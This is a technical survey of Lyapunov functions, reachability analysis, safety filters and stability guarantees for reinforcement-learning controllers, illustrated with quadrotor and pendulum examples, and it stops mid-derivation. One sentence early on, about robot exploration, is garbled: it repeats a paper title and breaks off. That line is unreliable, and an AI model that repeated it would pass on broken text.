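# Lyapunov and reachability methods in learning-based control, and their reception in AI alignment research

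## Stability, safe sets and learning controllers

Lyapunov functions and reachability analysis are tools from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems. A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is used to prove that a system will settle at a target. Reachability analysis identifies the situations from which a system can still avoid an accident. Both predate the machine-learning methods that robots now use. From about 2000, researchers who knew both control theory and machine learning began to adapt these tools to controllers that learn from experience, so that a robot could improve without damaging itself while learning. AI alignment research, which tries to make advanced AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, also deals with learning systems that may do harm, but it has made little use of this work.

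### A quadrotor near the floor

A quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, described one that flies straight up and down in a room by two numbers, its altitude and its vertical velocity. Those two numbers are its *state*. The *action* is the motor thrust, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes given an action:

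$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x)$$

Here $x_1$ is altitude, $x_2$ is velocity, $u$ is thrust and $g$ is gravitational acceleration, −9.8 m/s². A dot marks a rate of change. The team found the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by placing the vehicle on a scale and measuring how much its apparent weight fell as the thrust rose. The last term, $d(x)$, represents all the forces that the model leaves out.

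A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that picks an action in each state. Because it looks at the state before it acts, engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control; a list of actions fixed in advance is open-loop control. The difference shows up in a system even simpler than the quadrotor. Let $x$ be the distance from a target, and suppose that without any action it grows by a fifth at each step:

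$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$$

The policy $u = -0.4x$ turns this into $x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t)$, so the distance shrinks from any starting point. A precomputed list of actions could do the same only if the starting distance were known exactly. Any error in that distance would grow by a fifth per step, so an error of one centimetre would become 38 centimetres after twenty steps.

### Learning by trial and error

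In both examples a person wrote the policy. Reinforcement learning finds one from experience. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets the problem up with an agent that acts on an environment and a reward function that scores each action in each state. The aim is the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is that expected sum for a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$. Most algorithms also apply a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function then satisfies the Bellman equation,

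$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V^\pi(s') \,\right]$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy picks and $s'$ is the state that follows. The equation reduces an endless future to one step plus the value of wherever that step leads. This also gives a way to improve a policy: compute its value function, switch in each state to the action with the best right-hand side, and repeat.

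All of this can be calculated when the dynamics are known. A learner that doesn't know them has to estimate the same quantities from the results of its actions. It learns nothing about actions it never takes, so it has to explore. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting dilemma, in which the algorithm can either act on what it already knows or learn more by taking actions that look worse and may be unsafe.

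*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the cultural gap between the two fields to the systems they worked on. Reinforcement learning developed on simulators, where unsafe policies do no physical damage and algorithms can run through millions of interactions, often with no safety constraint at all. Control engineers worked on physical plants, where stability and safety come first and optimality is often secondary. A quadrotor with its rotors off falls one metre in under half a second, so a learning controller has little time to discover that it needs thrust. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem that reinforcement learning algorithms deliver a good policy only in the long run, and the policies they try along the way may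 break the machine.

Some researchers have accepted crashes or wear as part of learning. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, flew a drone into objects 11,500 times over 40 flying hours and trained a network on the images that led up to each collision. The network learned from labelled images rather than rewards, so this was not reinforcement learning. The crashes were practical because the hulls were cheap and easy to replace. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a four-legged robot from about 2,200 US dollars in parts. It is sturdy enough to withstand the wear of exploration and learns to walk in about an hour. Other teams have used human or physical safeguards. Fisac and colleagues list a pilot ready to take over a helicopter, an empty test track for a skidding car and a net around a quadrotor.

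None of that helps much with a car in traffic, and newer learners have not removed the problem. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, from *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026)

One paper describes an agent that writes programs to run a robot and turns each accident into a rule for later programs. It added one rule after a turn swung the rear of the robot's base into a cabinet, and another after an odd arm posture drove a different robot's elbow into a camera.

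*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measures damage by the number of times a robot falls. Its method hands control to an existing recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a region that the designer has marked as safe. Compared with a standard algorithm, it cut falls during training by factors of 21, 43 and 255 on three simulated robots. The method does not guarantee safety, since 8.7% of the recoveries on one of the three robots still ended in a fall.

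### Lyapunov's condition

A guarantee needs a proof about every future step, and Lyapunov's method gets one from a condition on a single step. Take dynamics $f$, a policy $\pi$ and a target state $s^*$. For systems that move in discrete steps, Vernade and colleagues define a Lyapunov function $v$ by

$$v(s^*) = 0, \qquad v(s) > 0 \ \text{ for } s \neq s^*, \qquad v(f(s,\pi(s))) - v(s) \le 0$$

A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy or of distance from the target. If its value never rises as the system evolves, a system that starts near the target stays near it. If the value strictly falls everywhere except at the target, the system converges there.

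Take $x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t)$ from above, with $v = x^2$. One step gives

$$v(x(t+1)) = (0.8\,x(t))^2 = 0.64\,v(x(t))$$

so $v$ shrinks by a factor of 0.64 each time. From $x = 10$ the state runs through 8, 6.4 and 5.12, while $v$ drops from 100 to 64, 41 and 26. Nobody needs to simulate the trajectory to know where it ends.

Real actuators have limits, so the result holds only locally. Suppose the action in the example cannot exceed 1 in either direction. When $|x| > 5$, the system drifts outwards at each step by more than the strongest action can correct, and its distance from the target keeps growing. Between −5 and 5, $v$ still falls at every step. These states form the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which this policy brings the system to its target.

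The hard part is finding $v$. No general recipe exists, and Vernade and colleagues point to thousands of papers over three decades that construct Lyapunov functions for adaptive controllers. Reinforcement learning can supply candidates as a by-product, though. If each step costs $x^2$, the total future cost in the example is

$$J(x) = x^2\,(1 + 0.64 + 0.64^2 + \dots) = \frac{x^2}{0.36} \approx 2.78\,x^2$$

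The undiscounted Bellman equation is $J(x) = x^2 + J(0.8x)$. So $J$ falls by $x^2$ per step, which makes it a Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp and colleagues used value functions as Lyapunov functions in their experiments.

The argument can fail when future costs are discounted, because a system can have a modest discounted cost without settling. For example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the system $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t)$ has a finite total discounted cost of about $3.57\,x^2$, even though $x$ grows without limit.

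### Failure sets, safe sets and safety filters

A system that settles is also not necessarily safe. The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter. For Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor, these are the states below the floor at 0 m or above the ceiling at 2.8 m. The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy can keep the system out of the failure set forever under any allowed disturbance.

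A state can lie outside both the failure set and the safe set. Suppose full thrust gives the quadrotor a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s². To stop a fall at 4 m/s, it needs $4^2/(2 \times 5) = 1.6$ metres. At an altitude of one metre, it has not yet hit the ground, but no policy can prevent the crash. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) make the same point in *The Safety Filter* with a drone that flies towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

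Reachability analysis works backwards from the failure set to find the states from which failure is unavoidable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The analysis finds every state from which the second aircraft could bring them closer than that, however well the first is flown. The remaining states form the safe set.

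Hsu and colleagues stress that neither stability nor safety implies the other. A quadrotor that wanders forever between one and two metres is safe but not stable, because it never settles. For a stable but unsafe example, let $x$ be the height above a hover point one metre from the floor, and let the dynamics under some policy be $x(t+1) = -0.8\,x(t)$, which overshoots the hover point at every step. The function $v = x^2$ still shrinks to 0.64 of its value at each step, so the system is stable. But from $x = 1.5$ the next state is −1.2, which is 20 centimetres below the floor. A region of attraction is also safe if the system cannot leave it and it contains no failure state. In this example, the states within one metre of the hover point form such a region, since $v$ stays below 1 from there on. Such a region may be much smaller than the full safe set.

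Once engineers have a safe set, they can build a *safety filter*, which changes a learned policy's action only when safety requires it. The quadrotor can briefly try almost any thrust when it is at rest high in the room, but when it is falling at 4 m/s with 1.6 metres to go, the filter applies full thrust whatever the policy proposes. The filter handles safety without using any information about the task, so the policy can be trained for the task alone. Fisac and colleagues tested this arrangement in flight. Hsu and colleagues caution that for most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute the least restrictive filter exactly. Practical filters therefore make compromises, such as the smaller safe set used by control barrier functions.

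### Bounding what the model leaves out

The figure of 1.6 metres assumed that the model was right. If unmodelled forces can reduce the upward acceleration by 1 m/s², the stopping distance increases to two metres and the safe set shrinks. The assumed range of such errors is called the *disturbance bound*. Fisac and colleagues describe the designer's dilemma in choosing it, since a wide bound greatly restricts the learner, but the guarantee no longer holds if the real disturbance falls outside the bound.

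A *Gaussian process* helps set the bound from data. This statistical model uses noisy measurements of an unknown function at some points to predict its value at any other point, with a standard deviation for each prediction. Nearby points usually have similar values under the model, so uncertainty is small near the measurements and grows away from them. If the model predicts a disturbance of −0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s², the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 0 m/s², and −1 is the value to plan for. Data from more flights narrow the interval, so the safe set can grow.

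How much such an interval guarantees depends on whether it holds at one state or at all states at once, because a trajectory passes through many states. The intervals of Fisac and colleagues cover the true disturbance with a chosen probability at any single state. Berkenkamp and colleagues make the much stronger assumption that theirs cover the error at all states and actions at once, with a chosen probability. Both depend on the statistical model describing the forces at work reasonably well.

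### What counts as a deliberate import

When a learned model replaces a known one, a borrowed theorem can stop applying without anyone noticing. This report's working definition of a *deliberate import* is a transfer in which researchers name the source of a result, keep its theorem, and state which of its assumptions the new setting breaks.

Berkenkamp and colleagues meet all three conditions. They credit Lyapunov's method to control theory and restate the theorem: if $v$ decreases at every state where its value is below some level, those states form a region of attraction. Applying the theorem takes knowledge of the true dynamics, which a learner does not have, so they require $v$ to decrease even at the unfavourable end of the model's confidence interval.

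In the scalar example, suppose the data place the growth factor of 1.2 between 1.1 and 1.3. The policy $u = -0.4x$ then leaves a multiplier of at most 0.9, so $v$ falls to at most 81% of its previous value at each step. If the data only place the factor between 1.0 and 1.5, the multiplier could be 1.1 and $v$ could grow, so the proof needs more measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues also cannot check infinitely many states, so they check a grid and require an extra margin to cover the states between grid points. Their guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, and they state that safe learning of this kind is impossible without further assumptions.

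Hsu and colleagues report that differences in terminology have split the literature on safe control, "with occasional reinvention of existing ideas under neighboring frameworks". Suppose a team trains a network to predict crashes, blocks any action with a high score and calls the result a danger critic. The team would have rebuilt part of a safety filter, and it might work well. But without the older theory, the team would have no reason to check whether a permitted action always leaves another permitted action at the next step, as a safe set requires.

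Some good work falls between the two. Daneshmand and colleagues cite the control literature on filters but give up its hard guarantee because, they say, nobody can ensure safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. They aim for fewer falls instead. They name their source and the assumption that fails but keep no safety theorem, so their work is not an import in the sense used here, and they don't claim that it is.

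## Lyapunov functions that keep a learner stable

Classically, a Lyapunov function proves that one fixed policy is stable. A learner keeps changing its policy and sometimes acts at random to explore, so a proof about its current policy soon stops applying. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by restricting the agent's actions without changing the learning algorithm. The designer chooses a Lyapunov function and uses it to build a few base controllers, each of which makes the function decrease. The agent learns only which of these controllers to run next, so every switching policy is safe, even a random one.

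### Switching among safe controllers

Let $T$ be the set of target states, $L$ a function that is positive everywhere outside $T$, and $\Delta$ a fixed positive number. Suppose that from any state $s$ outside $T$, every available action leads either into $T$ or to a state $s'$ with

$$L(s) - L(s') \ge \Delta$$

If a nonnegative function $L$ falls by at least $\Delta$ at every step outside the target set $T$, a system starting in state $s$ enters $T$ within $L(s)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up. If $L$ starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step, the system arrives in at most 20 steps. Without a minimum drop, $L$ could keep falling while the system never reaches $T$, just as the sequence 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on never goes below 1. Since $L$ never rises on the way, the system also stays in states where $L$ is no higher than at the start, and the designer can use this bound as a safety limit.

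For noisy systems, Perkins and Barto proved a weaker result. If $L$ is bounded above and every step has at least some fixed positive chance of lowering $L$ by $\Delta$, the system reaches $T$ with probability 1, but the theorem gives no fixed time by which it must do so.

Their first test problem was a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging and balance. In units where its mass, its length and gravity all equal 1, it obeys

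$$\ddot\theta = \sin\theta + u$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $u$ is the motor's torque, at most 0.225 in either direction. Holding the pendulum horizontal would take a torque of 1, so the motor can't simply lift it. It has to swing the pendulum back and forth and build up energy. The mechanical energy is

$$E = 1 + \cos\theta + \tfrac12\dot\theta^2, \qquad \dot E = \dot\theta\,u$$

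The energy $E$ is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. The second equation shows that torque in the direction of motion always adds energy, so $L = 2 - E$ can serve as the Lyapunov function. Once $E$ reaches 2, the motor can switch off and let the pendulum coast to the top. Perkins and Barto built two controllers on this rule, one with full torque and one with half, and adjusted both near the angles where the torque would balance gravity and the pendulum could stall.

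They then compared four agents, each using less of this knowledge than the one before. Each agent had 25 separate training runs, with a test after every learning trial. Trials were limited to 900 steps, and a full step lasted one second.

| Controllers the agent could choose | First ten tests that succeeded | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
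| The two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Those two, plus constant torque either way | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | hit the limit |
| Constant torque either way | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | hit the limit |
| Constant torque, plus a linear balancing controller | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | hit the limit |

The restricted agent never failed, but it was about 12% slower than the least restricted one. The energy rule explains most of the gap. Energy rises slowly when the pendulum is nearly still, as it is at each turn. A faster policy briefly pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum around quickly, which loses energy at first but gains more later. The restricted agent could not do this. The agent in the last row could also keep pushing after $E$ reached 2 and brake near the top.

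The second row shows that good controllers are not enough if the agent can also choose bad ones. That agent could repeat a constant torque forever, sending the pendulum round a cycle that never reached the top. In learning trials, it always escaped because a tenth of its actions were random, and its longest trial took 80.9 seconds. Tests had no random exploration, so the agent could stay stuck in the cycle.

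A simulated robot arm with three joints gave a similar result. Here the Lyapunov function came from a standard linear controller. Perkins and Barto let the other controllers run only while they made $L$ fall fast enough, and otherwise the standard one took over. This is close to a safety filter, with a Lyapunov function in place of a safe set. After training, the restricted agent's movements scored 320 on average, against 284 for the unrestricted agent, on a measure that combines distance from the target with effort (lower is better). But the restricted agent's worst single test scored 2,412, compared with 244,510 for the unrestricted agent. On a pendulum with random disturbances, the restriction did not measurably worsen performance. By the end of training, the restricted agent spent 193 of 999 seconds away from upright, and the unrestricted one 203.

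Perkins and Barto trace the idea to a 1960 survey by Kalman and Bertram, who knew that a system can descend a Lyapunov function in several ways and that a designer can choose among them to optimise something else. Perkins and Barto added a learner, which they treat as a black box. They concede that their method needs known dynamics, and that when the dynamics are known an agent can learn in simulation, where accidents don't matter and the guarantee is less needed.

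### Proving a decrease with an uncertain model

Berkenkamp and colleagues took on the harder case, in which the dynamics are partly unknown and the policy itself changes. They split the dynamics into a prior model $h$, which an engineer can write down from physics, and an unknown error $g$:

$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t)$$

The method uses a Gaussian process to learn $g$ from measurements. It also needs a Lyapunov function $v$ and an initial policy, possibly designed on the prior model, that stabilises the system in some small region. The dynamics and the policy must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a known limit on how fast their outputs can change with their inputs. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, moving its input by 0.1 changes its output by at most 0.3.

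After $n$ measurements, the Gaussian process predicts the next state as $\mu_n$ with uncertainty $\sigma_n$. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state lies within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction everywhere and at all times. They turn this into an interval for the next value of the Lyapunov function:

$$v(\mu_{n-1}(x,u)) \;\pm\; L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x,u)$$

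Here $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$. The upper end of the interval, $u_n(x,u)$, is the worst case. If it is below $v(x)$, then $v$ decreases for any dynamics within the model's uncertainty.

More data can let the method certify a policy that it couldn't certify before. For example, let $x(t+1) = a\,x(t)$, where $a$ already includes the effect of the policy, and take $v = |x|$. (Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a differentiable $v$, which $|x|$ is not at zero, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) If the model places $a$ between 0.7 and 1.1, $v$ could grow by as much as 10% in one step, so the method can't certify the policy, even if the true $a$ is 0.85. If further measurements narrow the range to between 0.75 and 0.95, $v$ falls to at most 95% of its previous value at each step, and the method can certify the policy.

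The method runs this test on a grid, with an extra margin for the states in between. Let $\tau$ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the size of the margin. If every grid point with $v(x) \le c$ satisfies

$$u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $v$ falls at every state with $v(x) \le c$, on the grid or off it, and these states form a region of attraction. $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy.

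In the toy case $L_v = 1$ and $L_f = 0.95$, and $L_\pi$ drops out because the policy is already part of $a$. So $L_{\Delta v} = 1.95$. With $\tau = 0.01$ the margin is 0.0195, and the condition becomes

$$0.95\,|x| < |x| - 0.0195$$

which holds only when $|x|$ is greater than 0.39. Closer to the target, the guaranteed fall is smaller than the margin, so the test fails even though the system is stable there. A finer grid shrinks this hole but never closes it. Berkenkamp and colleagues fill it with the initial policy: they count the condition as met, for that policy's actions, in the region where it is already known to work.

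Fine grids take a lot of computation. Making $\tau$ ten times smaller requires 100 times as many points for a pendulum, whose state is two numbers, and a million times as many for a system whose state is six. The paper says that larger systems would need a grid that adapts to the problem.

The system could move from a point that passes the test to one that doesn't, so the algorithm searches for the largest $c$ at which every grid point with $v(x) \le c$ passes. The set of states with $v(x) \le c$ is called a level set, and a system whose $v$ keeps falling can't leave it. Suppose the narrow range for $a$ in the toy case holds only up to $|x| = 3$, because the learner has no data further out. The certified level set then ends at $|x| = 3$. In the theoretical version, the algorithm searches over policies and values of $c$ together and picks the pair with the largest $c$.

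To enlarge this region, the learner needs new measurements. The algorithm allows an exploratory action if the system is sure to land inside the region, that is, if $u_n(x,u) \le c_n$, where $c_n$ is the current limit. The action doesn't have to lower $v$. At $x = 2$ in the toy case, the learner could add an outward push of up to 1.1, since $0.95 \times 2 + 1.1 = 3$. At $x = 2.9$ it could add only 0.245. Among the allowed pairs of state and action, the algorithm chooses the one with the widest interval, because it has the most to learn there. The current policy can then bring the system back towards the target. Measurements near the edge narrow the interval just beyond it, and the region grows.

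Theorem 4 describes how far this can go. It requires the unknown error $g$ to be smooth, in a sense that puts a limit $B_g$ on its size and roughness, and it sets the width of the intervals by

$$\beta_n = B_g + 4\sigma\sqrt{\Gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ rounds of measurement could reveal about $g$. Let $\mathcal{V}(c_n)$ be the certified level set, $\mathcal{R}_{\pi_n}$ the true region of attraction, and $S_n$ the set of state-action pairs that the algorithm considers safe to try. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

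$$\mathcal{V}(c_n) \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{\pi_n}, \qquad f(x,u) \in \mathcal{R}_{\pi_n} \text{ for all } (x,u) \in S_n, \qquad \bar R_\epsilon(S_0) \subseteq S_n \subseteq \bar R_0(S_0)$$

The first part means that the algorithm never certifies a state outside the true region of attraction, and the second that no experiment takes the system out of that region. The third part compares the learner with an idealised baseline that starts from the same safe set $S_0$ and can learn the next value of $v$ to within $\epsilon$ wherever it can safely go. After a finite number of measurements, the learner has found everything this baseline would find, and it accepts only pairs that a baseline with perfect accuracy would also accept. The number of measurements grows with the number of grid pairs to explore and with $1/\epsilon^2$, so it can be very large. The result also assumes that the learner can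 reach the states it needs to measure, which Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge is not always possible.

### The pendulum and the shortcuts

Solving the joint search over policies and level sets exactly is feasible only in very small problems, so Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a version that improves the policy first and certifies it afterwards. Gradient descent lowers the sum of the expected discounted cost under the average model and a penalty where $v$ might not fall enough. The algorithm then computes the new policy's certified region. If the region has shrunk, the learner can go back to the old policy. This version keeps the safety guarantee in principle but gives up the guarantee of full exploration.

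They tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The prior model was deliberately wrong. It was linear, ignored friction and assumed too small a mass, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy also performed much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

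This run departs from the theory in three ways. Berkenkamp and colleagues used local Lipschitz constants for $v$ instead of a single global one, which speeds up learning without weakening the guarantee. They also suggest trying only actions close to the current policy, which saves data. Most importantly, they fixed $\beta_n = 2$ because they found the theoretical intervals too wide for efficient learning. For a normal distribution, that covers the truth about 95% of the time at any one state. Theorem 2 needs the intervals to hold at all states at once, but the pendulum run had only state-by-state coverage, like Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly related, so the chance that all the intervals hold may still be high, but the paper gives no figure for it. The experiment shows that the method can work on a system with two state variables, but the probability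 in the theorem does not apply to this run.

### When a value function is a Lyapunov function

Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's value function as the Lyapunov function in the pendulum experiment. They state that value functions are Lyapunov functions if the cost of a step is positive everywhere except at the target. Their one-line derivation has no discount factor, and its inequality is printed the wrong way round. Without a discount the claim is right, because the value falls at each step by the cost of that step. But the algorithm minimises a discounted cost, which this argument does not cover.

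Let $r(x)$ be the cost of a step from $x$, and let $x'$ be the next state. With discount factor $\gamma$, the total future cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(x) = r(x) + \gamma J(x')$$

Subtracting this from $J(x')$ gives

$$J(x') - J(x) = (1-\gamma)\,J(x') - r(x)$$

So the value falls only where the step cost exceeds $(1-\gamma)$ times the next value. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the unstable system $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t)$ had a value of about $3.57x^2$, and its next value is about $5.14x^2$. Half of that is $2.57x^2$, which is more than the step cost of $x^2$, so the value rises. For the stable system $x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t)$, the next value is about $0.94x^2$. Half of that is $0.47x^2$, which is less than the step cost, so the value falls.

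Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, turned this into a test that needs only an upper bound on the value. The optimal policy is stable if its value at each state is at most $C$ times the smallest possible step cost there, with

$$C < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the total future cost may be almost 100 times the cost of the current step, compared with a limit of 10 times at $\gamma = 0.9$. Any reasonably good policy with a known cost gives an upper bound, so an engineer can apply the test without finding the optimal policy.

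The test can fail on a stable system. Gaitsgory and colleagues give a linear example with two state variables, where their simple condition holds only for $\gamma$ above about 0.846. A sharper version, which uses the optimal policy's actual cost, holds down to about 0.334. The system is stable down to about 0.312. Just below 0.334, the value rises from some states even though the system always settles.

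Cases in which the optimal policy itself is unstable are more worrying. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)$ with step cost $x^2 + u^2$. Its optimal policy is stable only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the optimal policy is about $u = -0.62x$. The state then grows by about 38% per step, so an agent that solved this problem perfectly would still lose control of the system. This policy is optimal because a strong correction adds to the cost immediately, while the growth adds to it only later, when costs are discounted.

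Giving the future more weight by raising the discount factor $\gamma$ doesn't always help stability, either. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give a linear example whose optimal policy is stable for $\gamma$ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable again above that. The system is stable without control, and when $\gamma$ is tiny the policy hardly acts. When $\gamma$ is slightly larger, the policy acts enough to make the system unstable. In the same example, the value function is a Lyapunov function only from $\gamma = 0.97$ upwards, so between 0.12 and 0.97 the policy is stable but the value function can't be used to prove it. De Brusse and colleagues also showed that for linear systems with quadratic costs, whenever the policy is stable, adding a suitable quadratic term to the value function gives a Lyapunov function.

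For nonlinear systems, Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* that a large enough discount factor still gives practical stability. This means that the system reaches a small neighbourhood of the target and stays there, though it may never settle at the target itself. The discount factor determines how strong this guarantee is. Another remedy is to put the Lyapunov function into the cost. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the optimal policy for such a discounted cost makes the system converge exponentially to the target from nearby starting points, provided that the optimal value function is finite and continuous. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) likewise treats the discounted case as needing extra conditions.

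This doesn't undermine the safety of Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, because their algorithm checks directly at each grid point whether $v$ falls and never relies on the claim. A value function that rises somewhere makes the certified region smaller or eliminates it, but it can't produce a false certificate. The gap would matter for a designer who skipped the check and took a trained value function as proof of stability.

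### Dropping the assumptions

Berkenkamp and colleagues' method required an initial policy, a Lyapunov function and a grid. Work since 2024 has removed each of these requirements, usually with a tradeoff.

Policy iteration can start from an unstable policy if the model is known exactly. de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024), in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, studied the loop of evaluating a policy and then improving it. Earlier results required a stable initial policy. Theirs requires only one with a finite discounted cost, and the loop produces stable policies after a known number of rounds. Discounting can give an unstable policy a finite cost. For example, the system $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t)$ with cost $x^2$ has a finite discounted cost for any $\gamma$ below $1/1.44$, or about 0.69. But $\gamma$ must also be large enough for the optimal policy to be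 stable, and a value that meets both conditions may not exist. The loop runs entirely on a known model, so the result does not protect a real machine during learning.

Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, started with no model, no stable policy and no Lyapunov function. They observed that standard algorithms often bring a system close to its target and then leave it oscillating there. To fix this, they modified an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates its value. Whenever the system comes near the target, the algorithm records what happens, first with no action and then with various actions, and fits a linear model to the data. It then uses control theory to compute the best linear policy for that model, and a term in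 the training objective pulls the slope of the actor at the target towards that of the linear policy. In simulations, the resulting policies settled at the target, while those from two popular algorithms did not. An automated solver then checked the trained policies for stability. Stability was not guaranteed during training, and a run that left the permitted region ended with a penalty.

*A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) keeps a guarantee during learning without being given a Lyapunov function, and uses the critic in its place. Each update must lower the critic's estimate of the remaining cost by at least a fixed amount $\bar\nu$. If no update can do so, a baseline policy known to reach the goal takes over for that step. The proof relies on the fact that the estimate can't fall forever. If it starts at 10 and $\bar\nu$ is 0.1,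 at most 99 updates can succeed, and after the last one only the baseline acts. The agent therefore reaches the goal at least as reliably as the baseline. On a small wheeled robot, it achieved a lower total cost than both the baseline and a standard learning algorithm when training was short. The guarantee covers only reaching the goal, so the agent may pass through states that a designer would want to forbid.

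Actor-critic methods can also learn a separate Lyapunov function. Earlier versions were slow because they needed new data from the current policy each time it changed. In *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, Gill and Constantiescu (2025) trained the function on data from other policies as well and added it to two standard algorithms. Both algorithms performed better on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor.

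Long and colleagues replace both the given Lyapunov function and the grid. They start with the value function from training and add a correction learned by a second network. They also relax the decrease condition, so the function may rise for a few steps as long as a weighted average over the next $M$ steps is lower than its current value. This suits a pendulum that has to swing away from the upright position before it can reach it. In the example $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)$, the one-step condition with a quadratic correction proves stability only for $\gamma$ above 0.81. Using two steps lowers this limit to 0.62, and longer horizons bring it close to the true threshold of 1/3.

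In tests of policies trained with standard algorithms, the relaxed condition held at all 10,000 randomly chosen states for swinging up a pendulum and all 1,000,000 for balancing a pole on a cart. This is strong evidence but not a proof, since a sample can miss a bad state. To get proofs, Long and colleagues trained policies and Lyapunov functions together and used a verifier that bounds a network's output over whole boxes of states. Using three steps instead of one more than doubled the volume of the pendulum's certified region, from 42.9 to 89.6. The gain was about 10% for a path-following vehicle and a quadrotor with six state variables. Verification took longer with three steps, and the method has not yet been extended to systems as complex as humanoid robots.

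The relaxed condition also weakens the safety guarantee. A system that starts in the certified region stays there under the one-step condition, but under the multi-step condition it may leave for a few steps before converging to the target. A proof of stability therefore no longer rules out reaching a failure state just outside the region.

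## Lyapunov functions for limits on expected cost

Many tasks have no target at which a system should settle. A delivery robot, for example, drives around all day, and its designer mostly wants it to arrive quickly without too many collisions. For such tasks, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a Lyapunov function to put an upper limit on the harm the agent should expect between now and the end of the task, rather than to prove that the system settles.

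Their setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which gives each step two scores. The first is an ordinary cost that the agent tries to minimise, such as time or fuel. The second is a constraint cost $d(x)$, for example 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total of the first, provided that the expected total of the second stays within a budget $d_0$:

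$$\min_\pi \; C_\pi(x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_\pi(x_0) \le d_0$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting state, and $C_\pi(x)$ and $D_\pi(x)$ are the expected values of the two totals from state $x$ to the end of the episode under policy $\pi$.

### From one budget to many small limits

A budget for a whole episode is awkward for an agent that picks one action at a time. The construction starts from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already stays within the budget, such as a slow one that avoids obstacles wherever it can. A Lyapunov function is then any non-negative function $L$ that is zero at the end of the episode and satisfies

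$$d(x) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[L(x')] \le L(x) \ \text{ in every state}, \qquad L(x_0) \le d_0$$

$L(x)$ resembles money set aside for future collisions. The first condition means that the sum set aside now covers the cost of this step and whatever the agent has to set aside afterwards. In the language of reinforcement learning, one Bellman step does not raise $L$. Applying the condition again and again from the start gives

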